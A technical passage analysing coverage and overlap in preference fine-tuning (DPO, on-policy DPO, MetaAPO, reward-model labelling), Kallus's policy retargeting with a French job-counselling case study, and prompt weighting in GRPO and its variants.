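Take two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt, and let $p$ be the true probability that a person prefers $y_1$. With unlimited labels for this pair, the average DPO loss is

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q),\qquad q=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

The policy enters the loss only through the ratio $\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)$, and the loss is smallest when $q=p$. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) prove a lemma about the policies that minimize this loss. Let $\pi^*$ be the KL-penalized optimum. Setting $\pi=\pi^*$ gives $q=p$, so any minimizing policy must satisfy $\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)=\pi^*(y_1)/\pi^*(y_2)$ for every two responses that the data policy can produce. Responses that it cannot produce appear in no pair, so their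 probabilities don't affect the loss. A minimizing policy can therefore give these missing responses any share of its probability, divided among them in any way, as long as the remaining responses keep the proportions they have under $\pi^*$. Minimizing the loss determines $\pi^*$ uniquely only if the data policy gives some probability to every response that $\pi^*$ can produce.

In the earlier three-response example, A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 and true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the developer's sampling settings discarded C, so the dataset compares only A with B. At $\beta=1$, the loss is minimized when B is 1.13 times as likely as A, regardless of C's probability.

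| Policy | A | B | C | Loss on A–B pairs | Expected reward if C is worth 2 | Expected reward if C is worth −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.700 | 0.290 | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Never gives C | 0.470 | 0.530 | 0.000 | 0.582 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| KL-penalized optimum if C is worth 2 | 0.448 | 0.505 | 0.047 | 0.582 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Gives C half the time | 0.235 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 0.582 | 1.26 | −0.74 |
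| Nearly always gives C | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.900 | 0.582 | 1.85 | −1.75 |

The last four policies all minimize the loss. More comparisons of A with B would not help to choose among them or show whether C is worth 2 or −2, so this is a structural violation of overlap. Which policy training reaches depends on where it started and on how the model generalizes from A and B to C.

### Two coverage conditions

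Song and colleagues asked in 2024 how much coverage DPO needs, and whether reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model can manage with less. They assumed that the reference policy had produced the data. Their stronger condition, global coverage, requires a constant $K$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le K\quad\text{for every policy }\pi,\text{ prompt }x\text{ and response }y.$$

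Since "every policy" includes one that always gives the rarest response, the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least $1/K$. In the example, $K$ is 100. It must be far larger for text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens, and their probabilities cannot all exceed $10^{-470}$, so $K$ must be at least about $10^{470}$.

The weaker condition applies the same requirement only to policies in a KL ball, meaning those whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most some $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ in the example, no such policy can give C more than about 8 percent of the time, so $K$ falls from 100 to about 8.

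The reason that DPO needs the stronger condition lies in how reward errors turn into bad policies. Both methods fit a reward $\hat r$, although DPO's is implicit in the policy. Suppose that $\hat r$ has a mean squared error of $\delta$ on responses like those in the data. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the best one for $\hat r$, so by that measure it does at least as well as $\pi^*$. Its shortfall on the true objective is therefore at most

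$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r(y)-\hat r(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[\hat r(y)-r(y)].$$

Reward errors matter only on responses that $\pi^*$ or $\hat\pi$ gives. If the importance weights of both policies stay below $K$, the mean squared error under either is at most $K\delta$, and the shortfall is at most $2\sqrt{K\delta}$. (Song and colleagues state a looser bound, proportional to $K\sqrt{\delta}$.)

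But $K$ must hold for $\hat\pi$, which nobody knows before training. With reinforcement learning, developers can keep the reward model's output between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy has no KL penalty, and $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well on the penalized objective. The average reward of $\hat\pi$ can exceed the reference policy's by at most $2R$, so its penalty is at most $2R$ and its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $2R/\beta$. It is then enough to have coverage for the policies within this bound.

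DPO offers no such guarantee because its loss constrains the policy only at responses in the data. Song and colleagues prove this with an example of three possible responses, only two of which the reference policy ever gives. Suppose that DPO underestimates the rewards of those two by 0.01, with $\beta=0.1$. This multiplies both of their probabilities by $e^{-0.1}$, which leaves 9.5 percent of the probability for the third response. The reward error on the data is tiny, but the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so the policy's penalized reward is minus infinity.

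Reinforcement learning in this analysis uses new responses but no new labels. The developer samples from the current policy, scores the samples with the existing reward model and computes the KL penalty on them. This limits the damage from a wrong estimate of C's reward, although it doesn't reveal the true reward. Suppose the reward model has learned 0 for A and 1 for B from the data without C, and its estimate for C lies between −2 and 2. At $\beta=1$ the resulting policy produces C between 0.1 and 4.7 percent of the time, whereas the DPO loss allows any probability.

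The two conditions can be formally much closer than this suggests. With rewards between −2 and 2 and $\beta=1$, the guaranteed radius is 4, and a policy within that distance can give C 93 percent of the time, so the constant is 93 instead of 100. A smaller $\beta$ makes the radius larger.

Song and colleagues also tested a compromise, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on the current policy's own unlabelled responses. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a model with 2.8 billion parameters had a win rate of 50.5 percent with HyPO and 44.4 with DPO, and its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49 rather than 69. When they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for chat, its length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 30.7 percent with HyPO and 28.4 with DPO. HyPO still did worse than full reinforcement learning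 on the summaries, so reinforcement learning probably has benefits beyond controlling the KL divergence. Where coverage is good, the DPO loss already has its minimum at $\pi^*$, so the extra penalty pulls the policy away from $\pi^*$ and back toward the reference.

Later work showed that requiring coverage of individual responses can be too strict. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) requires coverage of only one policy, $\pi^*$, and measures it by reward errors instead of importance weights. For every reward function that the model can represent, the mean squared error under $\pi^*$ must be at most $K$ times the error under the sampling policy. If the model can represent only rewards in which C is worth twice as much as B when A is worth 0, comparisons of A with B determine the reward of C, so the condition holds even though C never appears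 in the data.

Under their assumptions, which include a well-specified model, the sampling policy does not affect which policy is optimal. It affects how closely a nearly minimal loss confines the learned policy to the optimum. If training comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible loss, then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\epsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{B}}{2}\cdot\frac{K\epsilon}{c},$$

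where $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum and $B$ bounds the log-ratios in the loss. A poor sampling policy raises $K$. The result is useful only if the model generalizes correctly, which the data cannot confirm. If C were really worth −2, the same comparisons and the same restriction would still give it a reward of 2.

### Why the preferred response can become less likely

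The DPO loss falls whenever the rejected response loses a larger fraction of its probability than the preferred one. Both can therefore become less likely during training, which researchers call likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. In the last row of the table, B has fallen from 29 percent to 5 percent even though people prefer it to A and the loss is at its minimum.

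Agarwal and colleagues observed the effect while training a summarization model with 770 million parameters. They measured quality by having Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare its summaries with those of the starting model. With DPO, quality peaked after about 2,000 training steps and then collapsed, while the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both fell steeply. When they instead used a squared loss with a fixed target for the gap between the two responses, the probabilities fell only mildly and quality did not collapse.

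By the end of training, the gap between the two log-ratios averaged 73 under DPO and about 5 under the squared loss. At $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 73 implies that the preferred response would win 99.93 percent of comparisons, which is hard to believe for summaries. Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, and with a single label the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. If many people labelled each pair, some would disagree, and the loss would have its minimum at a finite gap. Part of the displacement therefore comes from having too few labels per pair, and it would remain even if the data contained every response.

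These findings agree with the bound, which is too large to be useful when the log-ratio bound $B$ is 73. But the experiment varied the loss and the reference term, not the sampling policy, so it does not test the role of coverage. The squared loss also changes the objective, because its minimum sets the implied reward difference to $2p-1$ instead of the log-odds of $p$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, response B's true lead of 1 over response A would become 0.46 even with unlimited data.

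Displacement can be harmless or even useful. Song and colleagues give an example with three equally likely responses, the third of which is missing from the data. Its features place it on a line with the other two, beyond the second. If people prefer the second response to the first, a model with linear rewards infers that the third is better still, and training raises its probability at the expense of both others. (The rewards printed in the paper make the third response the worst. The example works if the two reward coefficients change places.)

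They also simulated 100 responses described by 16 features, with comparisons among only 50 of the responses. DPO and reinforcement learning both lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses and correctly raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second simulation, where the responses shared no features, DPO moved probability to missing responses without any evidence that they were good. A falling probability for preferred responses therefore doesn't show by itself that training has failed, and the developer has to look at what the model now writes in their place.

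### Collecting new responses with the current policy

A more direct remedy is to sample responses from the model being trained and have someone label them. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compares online and offline versions that have the same loss and hyperparameters and differ only in where the responses come from.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, January 2026) analyses a simple version called on-policy DPO. In each round the developer samples pairs from the current policy, obtains labels and minimizes the DPO loss on the new batch, always with the original reference policy. If the first batch is large enough, the updated policy is closer to $\pi^*$ and more often gives the responses that $\pi^*$ favours, so the next batch contains more comparisons of them. In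 the three-response example with C restored to the data policy and $\beta=1$, 1,000 pairs contain about six comparisons of C with B at first and about 48 once the policy is near the optimum.

The analysis makes several assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labeller's preferences are exactly the true ones.
- The logarithm of the policy's ratio to the reference is, up to a constant for each prompt, a linear function of known features, and this policy class contains $\pi^*$.
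- The responses that $\pi^*$ gives vary along every feature.
- Coverage does not worsen too erratically as policies get further from $\pi^*$.

Let $R$ bound the distance between the parameters of the starting policy and those of $\pi^*$, and let $K$ be the worst coverage of $\pi^*$ by any policy within that distance, measured on the features. To estimate the parameters to within $\varepsilon$, an offline learner needs on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ pairs in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about $\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ rounds, each with a batch on the order of $K$ or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, whichever is larger. With $K=10{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the offline learner needs about 100 million pairs, while on-policy DPO needs about 1.6 million, spread over about six rounds of 250,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, some of which grow with the number of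 features, so they are useful only for a rough comparison of the two methods.

The variety assumption can fail when the KL penalty is small. At $\beta=0.1$ the optimal policy in the example gives C 99.9 percent of the time, so labellers would almost always be comparing C with itself. Fewer than three in 1,000 on-policy pairs would contain two different responses.

On-policy sampling still needs a first batch at least on the order of $K$, and it can fail to learn anything. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives an example with two responses, with rewards of 1 and ½, where the reference policy almost never gives the better one. With $\beta=0.01$, the reference policy could give the better response with probability 1 in 72 billion, and the KL-penalized optimum would still give it nearly all the time. On-policy DPO samples only the worse response, learns nothing from comparing it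 with itself and can return the reference policy in every round. This overlap violation is practical, because the better response has a nonzero probability, but no realistic sampling budget would fix it.

Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen in advance to make the comparisons informative about every feature. The required number of pairs then no longer depends on $K$, and two rounds are enough. But their method must solve a separate design problem for every prompt, over all possible responses, which would be impractical for open-ended text without further approximations.

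Their experiments with ordinary on-policy DPO used a reward model as the labeller. On the Reddit summaries, with five runs of each method, a model with about a billion parameters improved over five on-policy rounds. The offline model, trained for five passes over the first round's data, levelled off early and then got worse. In a chat experiment with Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.0 percent before training. It was 41.3 percent after three passes of offline DPO, and 39.8, 43.2 and 45.4 percent after successive on-policy rounds. A separate model judged the summaries, which makes it less likely that the gains come only from exploiting the reward model. But the on-policy summarizer received five batches of labelled pairs and the offline one received only one, so some of the on-policy summarizer's advantage may come from having more data rather than from having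 on-policy data.

### Spending labels where they help most

Labelling new responses to every prompt is expensive, and many prompts may not need it. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaAPO, which chooses for each prompt whether to generate new responses. It scores each pair in an existing dataset by how well the current policy agrees with the label, measured as the logarithm of the probability that DPO assigns to that label. A small neural network converts this score to a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1-w$, the current policy writes eight new responses, and a reward model picks the best and worst of them as a new pair. Training on that prompt multiplies the loss on the old pair by $w$ and the loss on the new pair by $1-w$. Every eight steps, an update to the small network lowers $w$ for scores at which the policy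 has been agreeing better with the new pairs than with the old ones.

With Llama 3.1 8B, MetaAPO won 47.5 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 43.8 percent for online DPO and 18.2 percent for offline DPO. It generated and labelled new responses for 58 percent of the prompts, hence the reported 42 percent saving in annotation. A reward model did the labelling, so the saving is in computation, not human work. MetaAPO's lead over online DPO was smaller with Qwen2.5 7B, at 49.1 to 48.3 percent. Yang and colleagues also tested simpler versions with Llama. Choosing half the prompts at random reduced the win rate to 42.6 percent, and weighting old and new pairs equally reduced it to 39.3 percent, so the weighting seems to matter at least as much as the choice of prompts.

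*Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents a method for choosing which new comparisons to collect. It assumes that rewards are linear in $d$ features. Each comparison gives information about the direction in which the features of its two responses differ. The method collects new comparisons in the direction with the least information, where the reward estimate is least reliable.

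The 2025 preprint *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* proves that one comparison targeted at a poorly covered direction can be worth up to $d$ ordinary ones, where $d$ is the number of features, if the old data cover most directions well and a few badly. Suppose there are 100 features and the weakest direction has 5 units of information. Fifty comparisons spread evenly over all directions raise this to 5.5 units, while fifty in that direction raise it to 55. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the information, so it falls by about 5 percent in the first case and 70 percent in the second. In tests on synthetic data and the Reddit summaries, targeted comparisons reduced the shortfall in reward by 57.5 percent relative to randomly chosen ones. These tests fitted a linear preference model and did not fine-tune a language model,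 for which nobody knows the relevant features in advance.

The method also pools data from users who appear to have similar preferences, which improves coverage but can bias the estimate. If the similarity threshold stays too loose, the estimate shifts toward other users' preferences, and more data from those users will not correct it.

### Does fresh data change the objective?

If the same people label the new responses, the reference policy stays fixed and the policy class is well specified, then $\pi^*$ remains the solution after new pairs are added, because it already satisfies the constraints they impose. When C was missing from the old data, comparisons with C rule out the wrong solutions and leave $\pi^*$. None of the remedies in the catheterization study could do this for a structural violation, because the patients had already been treated. A developer, however, can often change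 the sampling settings and ask for more labels.

With a misspecified policy class, the source of the responses affects the result even with unlimited data. Suppose A's reward is 0 and the true rewards of B and C are 1 and 0, but the model can only represent rewards in which C's is twice B's. At $\beta=1$, DPO on pairs from the original data policy gives B a reward of about 0.85. If the developer resamples from the latest policy until nothing changes, B's reward is about 0.69, because C now appears more often and overestimating its reward adds more to the loss. Neither estimate is correct, but the second fits better on the responses that the model now gives.

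Moving the reference policy causes a larger change. Some iterative methods penalize each round's departure from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. Kim and colleagues show that if every round reaches its optimum, the policy after $k$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$. Ten rounds at $\beta=1$ therefore give the same policy as one round at $\beta=0.1$. In the example, the probability of C rises from 4.7 to 99.9 percent. This may suit a developer who wants only the highest reward, but the final policy no longer maximizes the penalized objective that each round appears to optimize. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, a method of this kind reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.8 percent in the third round and fell to 42.9 percent by the fifth.

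MetaAPO can change the objective too, since its weights depend on the label as well as the prompt. If two people disagree about the same pair, their labels can receive different weights depending on which one agrees with the current policy. If labels that agreed with the policy counted twice as much as the others, a response that the policy prefers and that wins 73 percent of comparisons would appear to win 84 percent, even with unlimited data.

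### When a reward model labels the new responses

The favourable case assumes that the labels on new responses contain new evidence about human preferences. In much of this work, a reward model produces these labels. Yang and colleagues train theirs on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 preferences that is also the source of MetaAPO's old pairs. This keeps the comparison with other methods fair, but the new labels then add no preference information to the old ones.

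In the three-response example, suppose that the reward model was trained only on comparisons of A with B, and that the policy can now generate C. The developer samples as many pairs with C as needed, and the reward model labels them all. DPO then determines C's probability. At $\beta=1$, this probability converges to 4.7 percent if the reward model assigns C a reward of 2, and to 0.1 percent if it assigns −2. A larger batch brings the policy closer to the probability implied by the reward model's extrapolated reward for C. The lack of overlap is now in the reward model's training data, and it is harder to notice because every new response has a label.

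Kim and colleagues acknowledge that on-policy DPO with an inexact labeller converges to the labeller's preferences. For a related method that trains directly on reward differences, their error bound contains a term for the reward model's error, which more rounds cannot reduce. The reward model may also become less accurate as training proceeds. Xiong and colleagues illustrate how a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses matches the true reward closely at first but less closely as the policy moves away from the initial one.

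Yet reward-model labels can help a great deal. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, online DPO more than doubled the win rate of offline DPO with no new preference information from outside the dataset. This is probably because the reward model generalized fairly well to the new responses, and training on them constrained the policy's behaviour where offline DPO had not. However, the benchmark may overstate the improvement. GPT-4 supplied the original preferences and a later version of it judged the answers, so an error that both versions share would not lower the score.

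Even a modest number of human labels on responses missing from the old data would show whether the reward model's predictions about them are right. Xiong and colleagues describe developers who collect new preferences from crowdworkers about once a week, using responses from each new model.

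## Reweighting people in a job-counselling experiment, and prompts and pairs in fine-tuning

A developer who cannot collect new responses can still reweight the existing records. In the catheterization study, such weights changed the estimand. When the goal is to learn a policy rather than estimate an average effect, reweighting can leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### Why the weights can drop out

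Kallus (2019), in *More Efficient Policy Learning via Optimal Retargeting*, set out when this happens. Let $\mu(a\mid x)$ be the average outcome of action $a$ for people with characteristics $x$. A policy's value is the average outcome when the policy chooses everyone's action. Kallus multiplies each person's contribution by a positive weight $w(x)$ and calls this retargeting. In the weighted population, a policy falls short of the best possible value by

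$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(X)\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\big\{\max_{a'}\mu(a'\mid X)-\mu(a\mid X)\big\}\Big].$$

No term in this average is negative, so the average is zero only if the policy takes a best action for almost everyone. A positive weight can make a mistake count more or less, but it cannot make the mistake count for nothing or turn a correct choice into a mistake. A well-specified policy class contains a policy with no shortfall, so the policies with no shortfall are the best in the class under every set of positive weights (Kallus's Lemma 2.1).

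The argument fails if some weights are zero, as they are after trimming. The original optimum still has no shortfall, but neither does a policy that treats the dropped people badly and everyone else well. The argument also fails if every policy in the class makes some mistakes, because the weights then affect which mistakes add least to the shortfall. Analysts often restrict the class on purpose, perhaps because they want a rule simple enough to read, or one that ignores ethnicity even though the adjustment for confounding has to use it.

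### Choosing the easiest population to learn from

If many weightings share one optimum, the analyst can use the one that makes policies easiest to compare. Kallus measures every policy against a fixed reference rule $\rho$. This subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, so it doesn't affect which one wins, but it removes noise that all the comparisons share. Let $\phi(a\mid x)$ be the propensity of action $a$ and $\sigma^2(a\mid x)$ the variance of its outcome. Apart from the variation due to which people are in the sample, the variance of the estimate is then $1/n$ times

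$$\mathbb{E}\Big[w(X)^2\sum_a\frac{\sigma^2(a\mid X)}{\phi(a\mid X)}\big(\pi(a\mid X)-\rho(a\mid X)\big)^2\Big].$$

This depends on the policy, and Kallus chooses the weights and the reference rule that make the worst case as small as possible. With two actions, the best reference rule is a coin flip. Any policy that always picks one action differs from a coin flip by one half on both actions, so the squared difference is always one quarter. With equal noise the expression becomes

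$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(X)^2}{e(X)(1-e(X))}\right].$$

Among weights with an average of one, this is smallest when $w(x)$ is proportional to $e(x)(1-e(x))$, by the same inequality that produced the overlap weights for average effects. Those weights changed which average effect was being estimated, but when the policy class is well specified, reweighting leaves the target policy unchanged and reduces the data needed to learn it.

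With three or more actions, each person's weight is roughly the inverse of $\sum_a 1/\phi(a\mid x)$, so a single rare action is enough to make a person count for little. The sum is 9 for someone with three equally likely actions and 54 for someone with propensities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, who therefore counts about a sixth as much. (For three actions and equal noise, Kallus adds one half to this sum. Working through the derivation gives a subtraction of 1 instead, which makes little difference to a sum that is never below 9.)

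### A simulation with an error floor

Kallus tested the idea on simulated people with two characteristics, each between −1 and 1. The treatment effect was the sum of the two characteristics plus one quarter, so the best policy treated everyone on one side of a straight line. Overlap was poor because treatment depended strongly on the first characteristic. The chance of treatment was 96 percent for people with a value of 0.5 on that characteristic, and only about one in 4,300 people with a value of 1 went untreated.

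Every method had to learn a straight-line rule. In the well-specified case, where the true boundary was a straight line, overlap weights reduced the average shortfall by about a factor of ten. Kallus then gave the methods only signed square roots of the characteristics, which bends the true boundary so that no straight line fits it. The weights still helped in moderate samples, but in the largest samples the shortfall of the reweighted methods stopped falling, and the ordinary doubly robust method did slightly better. The shortfall levelled off because the reweighted methods find the best line for the reweighted population rather than the original one, and more data cannot correct this.

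One compromise is to pad the weights, using $e(1-e)/\{c+e(1-e)\}$ for some constant $c$. A small $c$ gives nearly equal weights, and a large $c$ gives nearly full overlap weights. With 2,000 simulated people, full overlap weights were best in the well-specified case, and padding brought only minimal gains in the misspecified case. Kallus doubts that these gains justify the effort of choosing $c$.

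### Job counselling in France

The case study uses an experiment with 43,977 unemployed people in France. Each received one of three offers: the standard employment service, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from a private one. The outcome was whether the person found work within six months, minus the average for that offer. A policy that gives everyone the same offer therefore has a value of about zero, and a policy can do better only by matching people to offers.

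The original assignment was random, so Kallus had to create the overlap problem. In each of 1,440 replications, Kallus drew a random 20 percent of the people as the training set and divided them into thirds by a score based on work experience, type of job sought and risk of long-term unemployment. Within each third, Kallus kept about three quarters of the people with one of the offers and an eighth of those with each of the others. Kallus then evaluated the learned policies on the remaining 80 percent, whose original random assignment was left intact.

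| Method | Value without reweighting | Value with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | 2.09 | 2.65 |
| Doubly robust | 1.14 | 1.93 |
| Direct (outcome model only) | −3.42 | −3.42 |

Kallus gives these values "in 1000's" without explaining the unit, so comparing them is more informative than reading them individually. The evaluation used the original population, so the scores already reflect any harm from learning on a different one. Reweighting helped even though the linear policy may have been misspecified, to an unknown degree.

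The direct method predicts each person's outcome under every offer and learns a policy from the predictions. Its policies did worse than giving everyone the same offer, probably because the outcome model fitted badly. Reweighting people does not correct wrong predictions, and it also had no effect on the choice of policy, perhaps because a linear policy could already follow the predictions closely. An unrestricted policy that gave each person the offer with the best predicted outcome scored −3.44, almost the same as the linear policy.

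The gains may not carry over to other data. If the three offers had been equally common in the original experiment, the propensities after the deletions would have been 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125 in every third, in a different order each time. Everyone would then have had the same weight, so reweighting would have changed nothing. The improvement must therefore come from the variation in the original assignment probabilities or from errors in the estimated propensities.

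### One style for two prompts

Suppose a model must use a new style of answer for both of two equally common prompts or for neither. The style raises the reward by 1 on the first prompt and lowers it by 0.6 on the second. The data policy used the style 2 percent of the time on the first prompt and 50 percent on the second.

| Weights | Share on the first prompt | Average gain from the new style | Decision |
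|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | +0.20 | Accept |
| Overlap | 7% | −0.48 | Reject |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 0% | −0.60 | Reject |

The equal-weight estimate is noisier. With 1,000 records and a reward standard deviation of 1, only about ten records have the new style on the first prompt, and the estimate has the wrong sign about 11 percent of the time. But overlap weights give the wrong answer almost every time, and do so more consistently as the dataset grows. Padding helps only if $c$ is below about 0.015, where the weights differ by less than a factor of two.

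If the model could choose the style separately for each prompt, it would use the new style on the first prompt only, whatever the weights. Reweighting would not help either, because each decision would depend only on the records for its own prompt. Reweighting can speed up learning only if prompts share parameters, and that sharing also makes misspecification possible. Language models share nearly all their parameters between prompts. A large model can easily learn to answer two prompts in different styles, so it may be close to well-specified for a contrast this simple. A small model, or one trained only briefly, may not be.

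Kallus calls retargeting a safe bet even under misspecification, because the population a policy is used on is rarely the same as the one it was trained on. That is a reason not to insist on the training population, but it isn't a reason to choose the overlap population in particular. In the example, it would justify overlap weights only if the second prompt became much more common.

### Weights on prompts

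The lemma extends to the KL-penalized objective. With $\pi^*$ as its optimum, a policy's penalized reward at prompt $x$ equals

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Only the second term depends on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so it has the same role as the loss from mistakes in Kallus's proof. Multiplying a prompt's whole objective, both the reward and the penalty, by a positive weight leaves the optimum for that prompt at $\pi^*$.

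Weighting the reward but not the KL term changes the optimum. Maximizing $w\,r-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as maximizing $r-(\beta/w)\,\mathrm{KL}$, so the weight rescales the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C and $\beta=1$, the optimum gives C, the rare best response, 4.7 percent of the time. Doubling the weight on the reward raises this to 16 percent, and halving it lowers it to 2.3 percent. The difference would remain even with unlimited data and a well-specified class.

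Dropping prompts works the same way. If the developer drops a prompt from the reward but still computes the penalty on it, the effective $\beta$ is infinite and the best policy for that prompt is the reference policy, which is a reasonable default when the data are uninformative. If the developer drops the prompt altogether, as happens when DPO loses all its pairs for that prompt, the objective no longer restricts the policy there. The policy's behaviour on that prompt then depends on how the model generalizes from other prompts. DPO similarly leaves the probabilities of missing responses undetermined.

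### Dividing by the spread of rewards

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training models on problems with checkable answers, includes a prompt weight that is easy to overlook. For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of answers, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then weights the prompt by dividing by the group's standard deviation. The result for each answer determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. Because the current policy writes the answers, limited overlap with an older data policy is no longer the difficulty, but a prompt that the model rarely solves still provides very few correct answers to learn from.

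*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division. For a prompt with success rate $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The weight is its reciprocal, which is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent and 4.6 at 5 or 95 percent. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that GRPO in effect maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose slope is this weight, instead of the average of $p$.

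Both functions are highest at $p=1$. Bay and Yearick (2026) observe in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that a model that can solve every prompt therefore has the same optimum with or without the division. They simulated 6,000 prompts, each with its own adjustable success rate. After 150 steps, the success rate on the quarter of prompts hardest at the start was 99 percent with the division and 88 percent without it. Because raising one prompt's success rate did not lower another's, the weight changed only how fast the rates rose.

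If a model cannot solve every problem, training it with GRPO may not lead to the highest average success rate. Suppose the model can either solve each of two problems 70 percent of the time, or solve one always and the other 30 percent of the time. The first option has the higher average success rate, 70 percent against 65. But the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is 1.98 for the first option and 2.15 for the second, so GRPO's objective favours the second.

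In practice the effect may be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Accuracy was 52.6 percent with standard GRPO, and 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs without the division by the standard deviation or by answer length. These differences were no larger than those between random seeds, and such a short run is weak evidence of where training would end.

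*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as a way of adapting the step size to each prompt. One of its variants also samples prompts in proportion to their standard deviation, so prompts with a small standard deviation appear less often but get more weight when they do. These two effects cancel on average, so this variant keeps the original objective even for a limited model.

#### When there is also a KL penalty

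Liu and colleagues assume no KL penalty, arguing that a rule-based checker stays accurate however far the policy moves. When there is a penalty, GRPO divides the reward, but not the penalty, by the standard deviation, so the division reweights only the reward. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in large groups the effective coefficient on the KL penalty is $\beta\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the current policy. As the policy settles on one answer, $\sigma$ falls and the penalty weakens further.

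For a question with two possible answers, the size of the reward difference then stops mattering. If $\beta=1$ and the reference policy gives the better answer 1 percent of the time, then by Vojnovic and Yun's formula GRPO settles at giving it 51 percent of the time, whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 0.001. Without the division, but with the same form of penalty, it would settle at 10 percent for a difference of 1 and barely above 1 percent for a difference of 0.001. The division changes the optimum even if the policy class is unrestricted.

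One repair is to subtract the penalty from each answer's reward before dividing by the standard deviation. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) rejects this because the result is not the arcsine objective minus a penalty. That objection matters less to a developer whose goal is ordinary KL-penalized reward. Dividing the reward and penalty together puts a positive weight on the prompt's whole objective, so $\pi^*$ is still a resting point. At $\pi^*$, every answer has the same penalized reward and every update is zero. In practice, however, the standard deviation also approaches zero as the policy nears $\pi^*$, so small errors can produce large updates.

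The division causes a different problem when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group, for example through a bonus for variety. It then weights groups from the same prompt differently, depending on their rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates that this can shift the mixture of answers that training settles on by up to 0.19, and a trained model with 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction.

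#### Dropping groups that all agree

Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong. Such groups would not have changed the policy, because every answer's reward equals the group average. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be of this kind, using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each.

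Discarding them saves computation but cannot help with problems the model never solves. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4 percent of the problems. Some of these may be structural violations of overlap and others practical ones, since a model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time.

If the trainer keeps resampling a prompt until its group is mixed, hard prompts gain weight. At a success rate of 5 percent, only a third of groups of eight are mixed, so resampling triples the prompt's weight. It also distorts the average that GRPO subtracts, since the mean success rate in mixed groups is 15 percent instead of 5. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. Each mixed group still moves the policy toward right answers and away from wrong ones, so if the model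 can solve every prompt, the distortion changes how fast it learns but not the policy it eventually reaches.

### Weights on pairs

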